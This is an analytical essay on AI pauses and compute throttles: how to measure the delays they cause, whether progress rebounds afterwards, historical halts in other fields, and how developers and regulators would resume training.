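Measuring the gap on a particular day is harder because companies release models at irregular intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the commentator scaling01, describes three ways to do it: find the US record just above the Chinese model's score, find the record just below it, or compare smooth trend lines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026. With Epoch AI's data, these methods put it 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months behind the US frontier, respectively. The error in Kimi K3's score matters more than the choice of method, because the score's 90% interval puts the model anywhere from three to seven months behind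 the trend line.

The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model in the same data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and a US model had passed its score seven months earlier. Kimi K3's release cut the gap to a little over four months, although Chinese capabilities had not advanced by almost three months in a day. An average over several years is therefore more informative than the latest figure.

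The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller on some measures than on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and Alibaba was the highest-rated Chinese company at 1,449. Under the standard rating formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. At the start of that month, the best US and Chinese models were eight points apart on the ECI, which is almost seven months of progress at the recent pace. Evidently, a model can be pleasant to use even if it is far behind on difficult problems.

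Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is not a newer estimate of the national gap, because American developers also release open-weight models, though many of the strongest are Chinese. The average gap in points was eight, and at 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes almost seven months rather than four, so gaps in points and months cannot be converted precisely into each other.

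None of these figures is the delay that the controls caused. That would be

delay from the controls = observed gap − gap without the controls

If Chinese developers would have trailed by three months without the controls, an observed gap of seven months implies that the controls caused a delay of four months. If they would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls have caused no delay. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first restrictions, so it has no earlier period from which to estimate the gap without the controls.

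The export controls probably reduced the growth of Chinese compute by less than half, or Chinese developers made up for much of the loss in other ways. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, halving that growth from October 2022 would have left Chinese models about 22 months behind where they would otherwise have been by July 2026. They were only about five months behind the United States that month. For both figures to be right, China would have had to be almost a year and a half ahead of the United States without the controls, which is hard to believe.

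Stockpiles can reduce or delay the effect, because a ban on new sales does not remove chips that a company already owns, which remain useful for years. Nvidia also designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened them in October 2023. Epoch AI's notes on training compute show that DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The start of the policy is therefore a poor choice for t*, and there may be no single date on which the throttle began.

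Smuggling also makes the size of the throttle uncertain. An evaluator needs to know how much compute Chinese developers actually lost, but smuggled chip sales go unreported. Developers can also rent chips in other countries or buy Chinese ones. If the capability gap stays small, compute could matter less than expected, or the controls could have removed less of it than intended. These two explanations have opposite implications for whether throttling compute would work elsewhere.

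The hardest problem is that Chinese developers can learn from American models. They can read published research, study how a new product behaves, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). A developer with few chips can therefore benefit from a competitor's large training runs. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with less than a hundredth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored within a point of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Better methods may explain much of this efficiency, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much came from copying.

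Followers could not have done this to the same extent if the leaders had also slowed down. The modest gap between the two countries may therefore understate how much a throttle on every frontier developer would delay progress.

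## Testing whether progress catches up afterwards

An evaluator who measures a delay soon after a pause still has to find out whether the delay lasts or the developer catches up using the chips and ideas it gathered during the pause.

### Three paths after a restart

Suppose every frontier developer stops improving its models for six months, at a time when the best ECI score normally rises by 15 points a year. When work resumes, the best score is 7.5 points below where it would have been without the pause. If progress continues at the old rate, the frontier stays six months behind permanently. If progress speeds up for a while, the frontier recovers part of the loss, or it might recover all of it, say within a year.

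| Time since the restart | Permanent delay | Partial recovery | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points behind | 7.5 points behind | 7.5 points behind |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2 years | 7.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The figures for partial recovery come from a formula by Gan, in which developers keep acquiring chips during the pause.

All three paths begin with the same drop in level, so the evaluator has to compare how fast the index rises afterwards. On the permanent path, it still rises by 15 points a year. On the full recovery path, it rises by 22.5 points in the first year and then by 15 a year again. On the partial recovery path, it starts rising at about 21 points a year and gradually slows. The first year needs its own fitted line, because a single line through several years of later scores would average the fast and normal periods and understate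 the rebound.

An evaluator would need about five releases, spanning seven months, to have an 80% chance of detecting full recovery within a year. Detecting partial recovery would take about eight releases, or a year. Both counts start with the first model that the pause affected and assume the same 13 record scores, scatter of 1.2 points and 53-day spacing as the earlier calculation.

Partial recovery is harder to tell from full recovery, and waiting doesn't help. The two paths are 3.4 points apart a year after the restart but only 1.6 points apart after two years, while the standard error of the extrapolated trend grows from about 1.5 points to 2.1. After a one-month pause, the whole gap is only 1.25 points, about the same as the scatter of a single release, so nobody could tell from public scores which path progress had taken.

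Progress may also speed up for reasons unrelated to the pause. For example, if AI systems take over more research at every developer, one that had just ended a pause could appear to be rebounding. A real rebound should fade as scores approach the path they would have followed without the pause, because the developer will have used up what it accumulated while paused. A general acceleration would carry scores past that path and also speed up developers that never paused.

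### What accumulates and what decays

Chips are the easiest resource to accumulate during a pause, because companies order them long in advance and can use them to serve customers until training resumes. Researchers can collect ideas from small experiments and published work. Data builds up as customers use existing models and those models generate training examples. Engineers can also get more from a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, so capability may keep rising during the pause itself, even if nobody trains anything.

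The earlier formula for a single training run shows how much these differences matter. At the growth rates used there, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, the delay to the next large run after a one-year pause depends on which of the two kept growing:

| What kept growing | Effective compute at the restart, relative to the start of the pause | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
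| Chips and algorithms | 12 times | None |
| Chips only | 4 times | 5.3 months |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 6.7 months |
| Neither | Unchanged | 12 months |

A ban on only large runs comes close to the first row, because companies can keep buying chips and running experiments. If a pause also stops experiments, the second row fits better. In either case, the developer must be able to go straight to a run as large as it would have reached by then without the pause, and it may have lost some of what it needs to do that.

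Researchers may leave a paused company for one that is still training, and investors may lose interest if its models stop improving. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a blog post, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI, so companies would invest less in chips, algorithms and infrastructure. Many of these improvements also have to happen in order. If engineers can discover a fault in their training software only by running it on a very large cluster, waiting a year doesn't help them fix it.

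Developers would also miss the experience gained from intermediate runs. A company that has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations will probably do better with 10²⁸ a year later than one that attempts the larger run directly, but nobody knows how much better.

These resources differ in how fast a developer can use them. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, each with its own size and rate of use. Installed chips are available as soon as a pause ends, while a better chip design still has to be manufactured and an untested idea may fail at scale. The paper also suggests that if powerful AI is close, pausing only software efficiency improvements could make the later takeoff much faster, because developers would have more capacity to run automated researchers when it began, and those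 researchers would still have the easy improvements to find.

### When an overhang matters

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman says that a limit on training compute would lead to rapid progress later only if developers suddenly escape the limit and can get most of the way back to where they would have been without it. They could escape because the government lifts the limit or they find a way around it. He measures the overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up training if they wanted to and were allowed to. If the largest legal run uses 10²⁶ operations and companies could promptly carry out a useful run of 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

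If the limit is stable and nobody can evade it, a large overhang has no effect, because developers cannot use it. But the limit might end abruptly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a foreign rival makes a startling advance. It may also end when developers meet a condition written into it. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advises those who design a limit to decide beforehand what will replace it. He prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, to a fixed ceiling that expires.

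On the second condition, he contrasts two simple models. In one, technology advances along an underlying curve whether or not developers are training, and they rejoin the curve when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between and doesn't claim to know where, but he thinks feedback makes a full return to the curve less likely. More capable models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, so a company that goes without them for a year also loses what they would have contributed.

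One way to separate the two models is to imagine that someone had found the chips in 2018 to train a model as large as GPT-4. If it would have been only slightly weaker than the real GPT-4, compute matters most, and a developer with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, the developer also needs the intervening years of research. The estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year supports the second possibility. Over the five years to GPT-4's release in 2023, that rate implies a roughly 240-fold difference in the compute needed for the same result. But research would still accumulate during a pause that let researchers continue their experiments.

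The same uncertainty affects two common objections to pausing: that the leader would permanently lose its lead, and that capabilities would jump back to their old path when the pause ended. Both cannot be fully true of a single company, because if it returned to its old path, it would regain its lead over rivals that had stayed on theirs. It could still fall behind for a time, and a rival might do something important with a temporary lead.

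### Gan's pause formula

Gan calculates how much of a delay survives when chips keep accumulating but capability research stops completely. In the hypothetical takeoff described earlier, the pause moves the end from T₀ to T_p, where

e^(γT_p) = e^(γT₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

T₀ is the length of the takeoff without a pause, and T_p is its length with a pause that begins at date z and lasts δ. All dates are in months from the start of the takeoff. As before, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every 12, so the growth rate of capacity, γ, is ln 2/12, or 0.058 per month.

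The last term is the research the developer missed during the pause. Capacity grows exponentially, so the total research done by date t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. A pause from z to z + δ removes e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz) from that total, which is the last term. The developer still needs the same total research to finish the takeoff, so it has to make up this amount after the restart.

For example, a 12-month pause might come at the start of a takeoff that would last 18 months without restrictions. Capacity normally grows 2.83-fold in 18 months, which gives the first term. The pause starts at z = 0, so e^(γz) is 1, and capacity doubles during the pause, so the bracket is 2 − 1 = 1. The sum is 3.83. Capacity takes 12 × log₂ 3.83 = 23.2 months to grow by that factor, so the takeoff ends 5.2 months late. If the same pause begins at month 12, capacity has already doubled, so the developer misses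 twice as much research. The sum is then 2.83 + 2 = 4.83, and the takeoff ends at month 27.3, which is 9.3 months late.

The next milestone still arrives 12 months late in both cases. A developer that would have reached a new capability the day after the pause began cannot reach it until the day after the pause ends, however many chips it has bought. The delay only shrinks at later milestones, which the developer reaches while doing research with more compute than it would have had at the same stage. What matters is how much progress normally separates the milestone from the start of the pause:

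| Milestone normally due | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the pause begins | 12.0 months |
| 6 months after it begins | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months |
| 18 months | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 2.0 months |

For short pauses, the remaining delay approximately halves with every 12 months of normal progress, which is the time research capacity takes to double. A one-month pause delays a milestone due a year later by about 15 days.

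If compute stops growing, the developer never makes up the delay. As γ approaches zero, e^(γt) approaches 1 + γt, and the formula reduces to T_p = T₀ + δ. The developer restarts with the same chips it had when it stopped, so it does research at the same speed and reaches every later milestone 12 months late. The same happens if the developer stops buying chips only during the pause and resumes when the research does. Slower growth makes up less of the delay. If compute doubled once a year and the takeoff would still have lasted 18 months without a pause, a 12-month pause at the start would delay its end by 7.6 months instead of 5.2.

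Gan's formula assumes that compute grows at the same rate with or without a pause, and that the research team resumes work at full strength. Resignations and canceled orders would therefore make the delay longer than predicted, while experiments that continued during the pause would make it shorter. The formula also makes the catch-up gradual, so an evaluator would see a steeper slope. After a 12-month pause, research runs twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause, and this advantage shrinks as the developer advances. The calculation for a single training run puts the whole recovery into the first release, so an evaluator would see a jump. With four times the chips and no new algorithms, that release would account for almost seven months of normal progress, or more than eight points on the ECI.

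Growing compute also shortens the time rivals need to catch up. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause that both sides observe, but under six months two years in, which matters if the agreement collapses.

### The argument that pauses backfire

Some critics argue that a pause could do harm by making later progress sudden. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, details this argument. Most proposals restrict model training but not chip research. Between 2006 and 2021, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use this hardware to train much stronger models. They would then have less time to notice and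 correct dangerous behavior in each generation before building the next.

A gradual end to the pause would help, but Belrose thinks it could not fully solve the problem, because the hardware companies may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Political pressure to lift the pause quickly would also grow as countries outside it caught up, and this could ruin a careful timetable.

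Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among 14 ways a pause could go wrong. He considers an overhang of algorithms as well as compute, and adds that society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them. Under many of his assumptions, though, the best course is to reach the capability for AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. A pause that late would leave little time for a rebound. By Gan's formula, a pause just before the end of the takeoff delays that end by the full length of the pause.

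Estimates of the hardware overhang differ. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three new generations of chips. If each were four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute when the pause ended. At Belrose's rate, it would buy only 2.3 times as much. The commenter extrapolates from how much faster one consumer graphics card runs models than its predecessor, so Belrose's rate is the better guide to the cost of compute.

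However, frontier developers' total compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, which also comes to 64-fold over three years. If better chips account for a factor of 2.3, the remaining factor of 28 comes from buying more chips. The overhang after a pause of a few years would therefore depend mainly on whether companies kept buying them. A ban on all use of AI would presumably stop most purchases, but a ban on training alone might not, at least at first, because in 2026 companies had more customer demand than they could serve.

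Spending growth may slow even without a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to plan and build the next expansion. If a tenfold increase took a year longer than it does at fourfold annual growth, compute would double about every ten months instead of every six. The 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff would then cause a delay of 6.9 months. Slower compute growth would also slow progress in the no-pause scenario, and Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's own projections show such a slowdown from about 2028. An evaluator who extended the old trend past that point would overestimate how much progress the pause had prevented.

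Epoch AI expects that developers could keep scaling up training fivefold a year for another year or two by giving it a larger share of their compute. A developer short of new chips could do the same to catch up after a pause, since final training runs have used only a small part of R&D compute. Its first model after the pause would then appear close to schedule. But it would have fewer chips for the experiments behind later models, so part of the delay might return. The evaluator should follow at least two generations of models before concluding that a developer has caught up.

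Developers also need time to learn how to run larger training jobs, which makes a sudden jump less likely. A reply to *AI pause will likely backfire* forecasts that progress would catch up gradually and only in part. That is reasonable for a pause of a year or less, when the old team is still there and knows its equipment. After ten years, developers would have far more hardware but no recent experience of frontier training, so the speed of the rebound is much harder to predict.

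A government can also lift the restriction in stages. In Gan's model, the developer has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause. If a rule then holds capability research to 12.5% of its compute instead of the usual 50%, the developer has the same research compute at each stage as it would have had without the pause, so it follows its old path exactly 12 months late. The rule prevents any rebound for as long as it stays in force, so whether progress speeds up after a pause depends partly on government policy.

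Belrose's objection still applies when such a rule ends, because research compute has to grow faster than usual for a time to return from 12.5% to 50%. If the government raised the limit evenly over three years, research compute would grow about 6.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. If it lifted the limit in a day, research compute would quadruple that day. Raising the limit gradually therefore replaces a jump with moderately faster growth, but only if the government keeps to the timetable.

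### Observations that would separate the views

The backfire argument requires recovery to be fast as well as large. After a one-year pause, the frontier is 15 ECI points below where it would have been without the pause. To close that gap over two years, developers would have to progress at 1.5 times the normal pace, which an evaluator might not notice, while closing it in a month would require 13 times the normal pace. The evaluator should therefore report how quickly capability recovered as well as how much.

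Historical cases could help. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for some, but Stein-Perlman doubts that any close analogue exists. The best evidence will probably come from the paused developers.

| Evidence | If the delay is permanent | If progress catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and construction during the pause | Companies cancel or postpone them | They continue as planned |
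| Small models trained with the newest methods on a fixed budget | No better than before the pause | Clearly better |
| First large run after the restart | Little larger than the last one, or larger with disappointing results | As large as the original plan for that date, with the expected results |
| Pace of progress after the restart | Same as before the pause | Faster at first, then back to normal |
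| Research staff | Many have left | The team is largely intact |

The test with small models measures how much algorithmic progress accumulated. An evaluator could ask the developer to train one small model with its methods from before the pause and another with its current methods, using the same compute for both. Comparing their perplexity would show whether the methods had improved. This might miss improvements that only work at large scale, so finding little or no improvement would not rule out a rebound.

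The first large run after the pause would provide more evidence. Before it starts, the developer can predict its perplexity from smaller runs. If a model trained with four times the previous compute matches the prediction, skipping the intermediate run did little harm. If the run fails or falls well short, the developer has to spend time learning what it would have learned by training during the pause. One run is still weak evidence, because large runs sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a pause.

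An evaluator can also examine chip orders, staffing and small-model tests while the pause is in force. If they point to a large overhang, the government or company can still lift the restriction more slowly.

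## What halts in other fields show

Arguments about whether progress catches up after a pause have so far rested mostly on models. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, AI Impacts looked at technologies that had stopped and restarted, and found that progress rarely caught up afterwards.

### The search for overhang

The survey covered several hundred graphs of technological progress. They came from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled to study sudden jumps. The survey looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend, and examined the cause wherever that pattern appeared. A pause counted only if something outside the field, such as a war or a law, caused it and better inputs drove the growth that followed. The survey also considered technologies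 that governments had banned and later legalized.

Optical fiber came closest to the expected pattern, but its pause had a technical cause. Engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the fourth generation of cables, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists found a better design. The US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 did impose a pause from outside the industry, and manufacturing in general improved while it lasted. The author found no usable figures on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so a sharp fall in price seems unlikely.

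Only the land speed record grew faster after a pause with an outside cause. Progress stopped in 1939, when factories turned to war production, and did not properly resume until 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, before stalling again. The jump came from jet engines, which engineers developed for military aircraft during the war but private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. The war therefore explains only part of the 24-year pause, because for much of that time racers were free to build faster cars but lacked the engines.

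The survey is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because the author selected graphs by their shape and did not count how many showed an outside interruption. One partial catch-up in five such graphs would mean something quite different from one in several hundred.

A reader of the survey objected that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a halt stops, while AI may depend chiefly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The land speed record supports this objection, because racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, and engines kept improving whether or not anyone was setting records. AI chips are a less clear case because, as the author points out, AI developers buy a large share of them, so a halt that cut demand for chips could also slow their improvement.

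The author also doubts that most bans would end cleanly enough for progress to jump. The groups that won a ban usually still have influence when it is due to expire, and governments often replace it with permanent rules. In one study cited in the survey, about 40% of the policies that voters had narrowly approved in US state referendums were still in force a century later.

After the survey came out, another reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship building among the main naval powers until the end of 1936. Aircraft improved quickly in those years, and the United States later built aircraft carriers in large numbers. Figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show overhang for the United States, where tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and perhaps for Italy, but for no other great power. However, a naval blogger persuaded the survey's author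 not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with supply ships and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war is also a simpler explanation for the American increase, since a country fighting Japan would have built many ships with or without an earlier treaty. The case is more useful as a warning about compliance, because Italy misreported the weight of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole, and Japan left the treaty.

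### Limits on funding for stem cell research

Economists have measured the effects of one restriction in biology much more carefully. Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, and James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy, which lasted until March 2009, was closer to a throttle than a halt because scientists could still use private or state money for new lines.

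Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect from citations. They counted how many papers from American and from foreign laboratories cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year up to 2007. For comparison, they did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the policy did not affect it, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields.

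In simplified form, the calculation compares two ratios:

relative US output = (US ÷ foreign citing papers on stem cells) / (US ÷ foreign citing papers on RNA interference)

Suppose American laboratories go from publishing as many stem cell papers as foreign ones to publishing half as many, while the ratio for RNA interference stays the same. Relative US output then falls by half, which is a shortfall of 50%. Furman and colleagues also adjusted for the year and for each founding paper's age and popularity, and they tried two other comparison groups:

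| Comparison group | Shortfall in 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighboring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Research on other stem cells | 28% (not significant) | 36% | None |

They consider RNA interference the best comparison, because laboratories that gave up on human embryonic cells could easily have moved to adult or animal ones. But that move would have raised American output on other stem cells and made the shortfall in the last row look larger, and that shortfall is the smallest. The policy may have discouraged American work on stem cells of every kind, or the comparison with RNA interference may exaggerate the loss. The yearly estimates are another reason for caution, because relative US output was already down to 64% in 1999, before the policy existed, although that figure is imprecise.

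The August announcement can't explain the drop in 2001, because these papers typically took six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. An evaluator who dated the restriction from the announcement would have counted some of the damage as part of the normal trend.

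US stem cell research output was lowest in 2003, at 40% of the expected level, and reached 79% in 2007, which was statistically indistinguishable from full recovery. The policy was still in force, but scientists had found ways around it. The 25 leading US universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this research physically separate from federally funded work. Papers by Americans alone fell the most, while papers they wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State funding contributed little at first because no state awarded research grants until December 2005.

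American laboratories' yearly rate of publication recovered, but they did not make up the work they had lost. To do that, they would have had to publish more than expected for several years, and the estimates of their output never rose above 100% of the expected level after 2001. The accumulated gap kept growing, though more slowly. The estimates may overstate the loss, because they compare American output with foreign output, and some foreign laboratories expanded to take advantage of the restrictions.

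Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States between 2001 and 2010*, reached a milder conclusion. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that Americans had contributed to 34% of them, compared with 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem cell research. Apart from a short lag in the early 2000s, they found no significant effect on total US output. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* likewise found no decline in the American contribution over time, but allowed for a short delay after 2001.

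These results are compatible with an early shortfall. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a shortfall in those years would hardly affect an average over the decade. Americans had also started the field, so their share might have been well above 34% without the policy.

Vakili and colleagues also show that research shifted to places with more favorable funding or rules. States provided $250 million in 2007, and output rose steeply in those that had begun funding early but fell in those that never did. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. The policy most clearly affected the activity it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. According to Vakili and colleagues, Moon and Cho's *Differential Impact of Science Policy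 on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2014) found that American performance in creating cell lines was about 6% lower than in the field as a whole, while countries with permissive rules increased their share.

Stricter rules had a much larger effect. Ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, restricted the research itself, typically by making it illegal. Together they contributed to 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Public attitudes may explain some of that difference, but donors could not offset a ban the way they could replace a missing grant.

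### Recombinant DNA, nuclear tests and gain-of-function research

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genes from different organisms and copy them inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into a common gut bacterium, but he called off the experiment in early 1972 after colleagues warned him of the danger (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The technique continued to advance, and in the summer of 1973 John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's own laboratory, and two other scientists cloned frog DNA in bacteria.

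In 1974, a committee under Berg asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. AI Impacts describes this as a ban on all recombinant DNA work, but Time's 1970s report *DOOMSDAY* lists only experiments with animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety precautions for most experiments, while keeping the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into guidelines, which became binding on federally funded research in June 1976, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Congress never made them law, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH funded the vast majority of projects and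 could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules.

The halt lasted less than a year and covered part of a field that had barely begun, so publication counts could hardly reveal a delay. The histories show that commercial interest grew in the meantime. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the halt was in force. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and laboratories were soon competing to clone the gene for insulin. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned it in early 1977 with a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier after April 18, so compliance delayed him by weeks.

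Some local governments added their own restrictions. Harvard and MIT agreed to stop experiments at the second-highest safety level while a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the risks. Time reports that the city let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Weapons laboratories had kept designing weapons during the pause. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, and both superpowers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. This looks like a rebound, though the number of tests doesn't measure how good the weapons were. A backlog of untested designs cannot explain the whole increase, because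 tension over Berlin was also high and each side was responding to the other's tests.

The US government's pause on gain-of-function research provides less evidence. In this research, scientists make a virus more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study it. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government stopped funding some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause when it adopted a new review process. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) mention the pause among recent events that seem to suggest scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they think the early recombinant DNA guidelines show that scientists can. The pause covered so few projects that a delay would be very hard to estimate from the number of papers.

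### How far these cases apply to AI

None of these halts resembles an AI pause in every respect, but they differ from one another in ways that matter for AI:

| Halt or limit | Inputs that kept growing | Where the work could go | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, from 1939 | Jet engines | Nowhere during the war | Unknown |
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Aircraft | Types of ship with looser limits | Known in advance |
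| Stem cell funding, 2001–2009 | Private and state money, foreign research | Other funders, states and countries | Unknown |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Methods from permitted experiments | Permitted experiments | Roughly known, because of the conference |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Weapon designs | Design work and preparations for tests | Unknown |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | General methods in virology | Other funders and countries | Unknown, as it depended on a new policy |

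American scientists could replace federal stem cell money because the sums were small. The government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private funders appear to have given a similar amount. A frontier AI developer could not replace its chips as easily, since Anthropic's compute bill for half a year was almost $9 billion. Work could more easily move to countries or companies outside the restriction, so an evaluator should track the output of the whole field.

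American stem cell research was also slow to adjust. It took about three years to begin recovering because universities first had to raise money and build separate laboratories. An AI pause of a few weeks would end long before developers could make a similar adjustment.

These older technologies also contributed little to their own development, so these cases cannot show how a halt would affect a field whose products help with the research.

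AI Impacts' survey is a reason to expect little catching up after a long ban that drives away investors and researchers. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a pause during which developers keep their teams together, continue small experiments and receive new chips. The nuclear moratorium is a closer precedent for that kind of pause, because the laboratories kept designing weapons during it and were ready to test them soon after it ended.

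## Judging whether a pause can be undone

An AI developer might restart training as quickly as the nuclear powers resumed testing in 1961 and still find that a competitor had overtaken it. It could also find every other developer restarting at the same time, with years of new chips. An evaluator therefore has to ask separately whether training can restart, whether the developer or country can regain its position, and whether a government can lift the restriction without setting off a rush to resume training.

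### Restarting a training run

Developers regularly save the state of a training run because hardware often fails in large clusters. A saved state, or checkpoint, holds the model's weights and the other values the software needs to resume from the same point. Barnett notes that an ordinary run produces many checkpoints, and that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that stops halfway may lose only the work since the last checkpoint. After a long pause, though, it may prefer to start again if its researchers have found much better methods in the meantime.

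Getting the chips back can take longer. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) repeats the advice that developers should plan which other projects would use the idle chips and should avoid promising release dates. This makes a pause cheaper, but the developer has to free the chips again afterwards. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example moved 150,000 H100e from reinforcement learning to customers. If those customers had signed year-long contracts, the developer could replace that capacity with new chips in just over five weeks at the growth rate assumed there, but its researchers were already counting on those chips for other work. Contracts can also speed up a restart, because a company that owes minimum payments for its compute loses money whenever chips stand idle.

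Reassigned staff can return within days, but those who resigned may not return. An evaluator can check whether the pause can be undone while it is still in force by asking for the leases, the names of the people who would run the restart, and a short trial showing that the checkpoints load and work.

### Who decides when to resume

A developer that can restart training may still need permission. Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related publications. Other developers do the same once they hear of the result. Developers resume only after someone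 has analyzed the danger and the model has reached a safety threshold.

The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | Law | A regulator |

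Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming could be higher than the standard for pausing, with more demanding and more varied tests. Suppose a developer must pause when its model succeeds at 20% of some dangerous tasks. If it could resume at 19%, a trivial change to the model or a lucky round of testing would end the pause. Requiring 10% would give better evidence that the model had become less dangerous, but it would also lengthen the pause by an amount no one could predict.

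They do not propose actual thresholds. They also concede that existing safety techniques may not be good enough, and that in some cases developers might need a fundamentally different approach to avoid repeating the problem. A pause with such a condition could last for years, even if everyone had expected it to last weeks. The monitoring milestone that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed also lacks an actual threshold.

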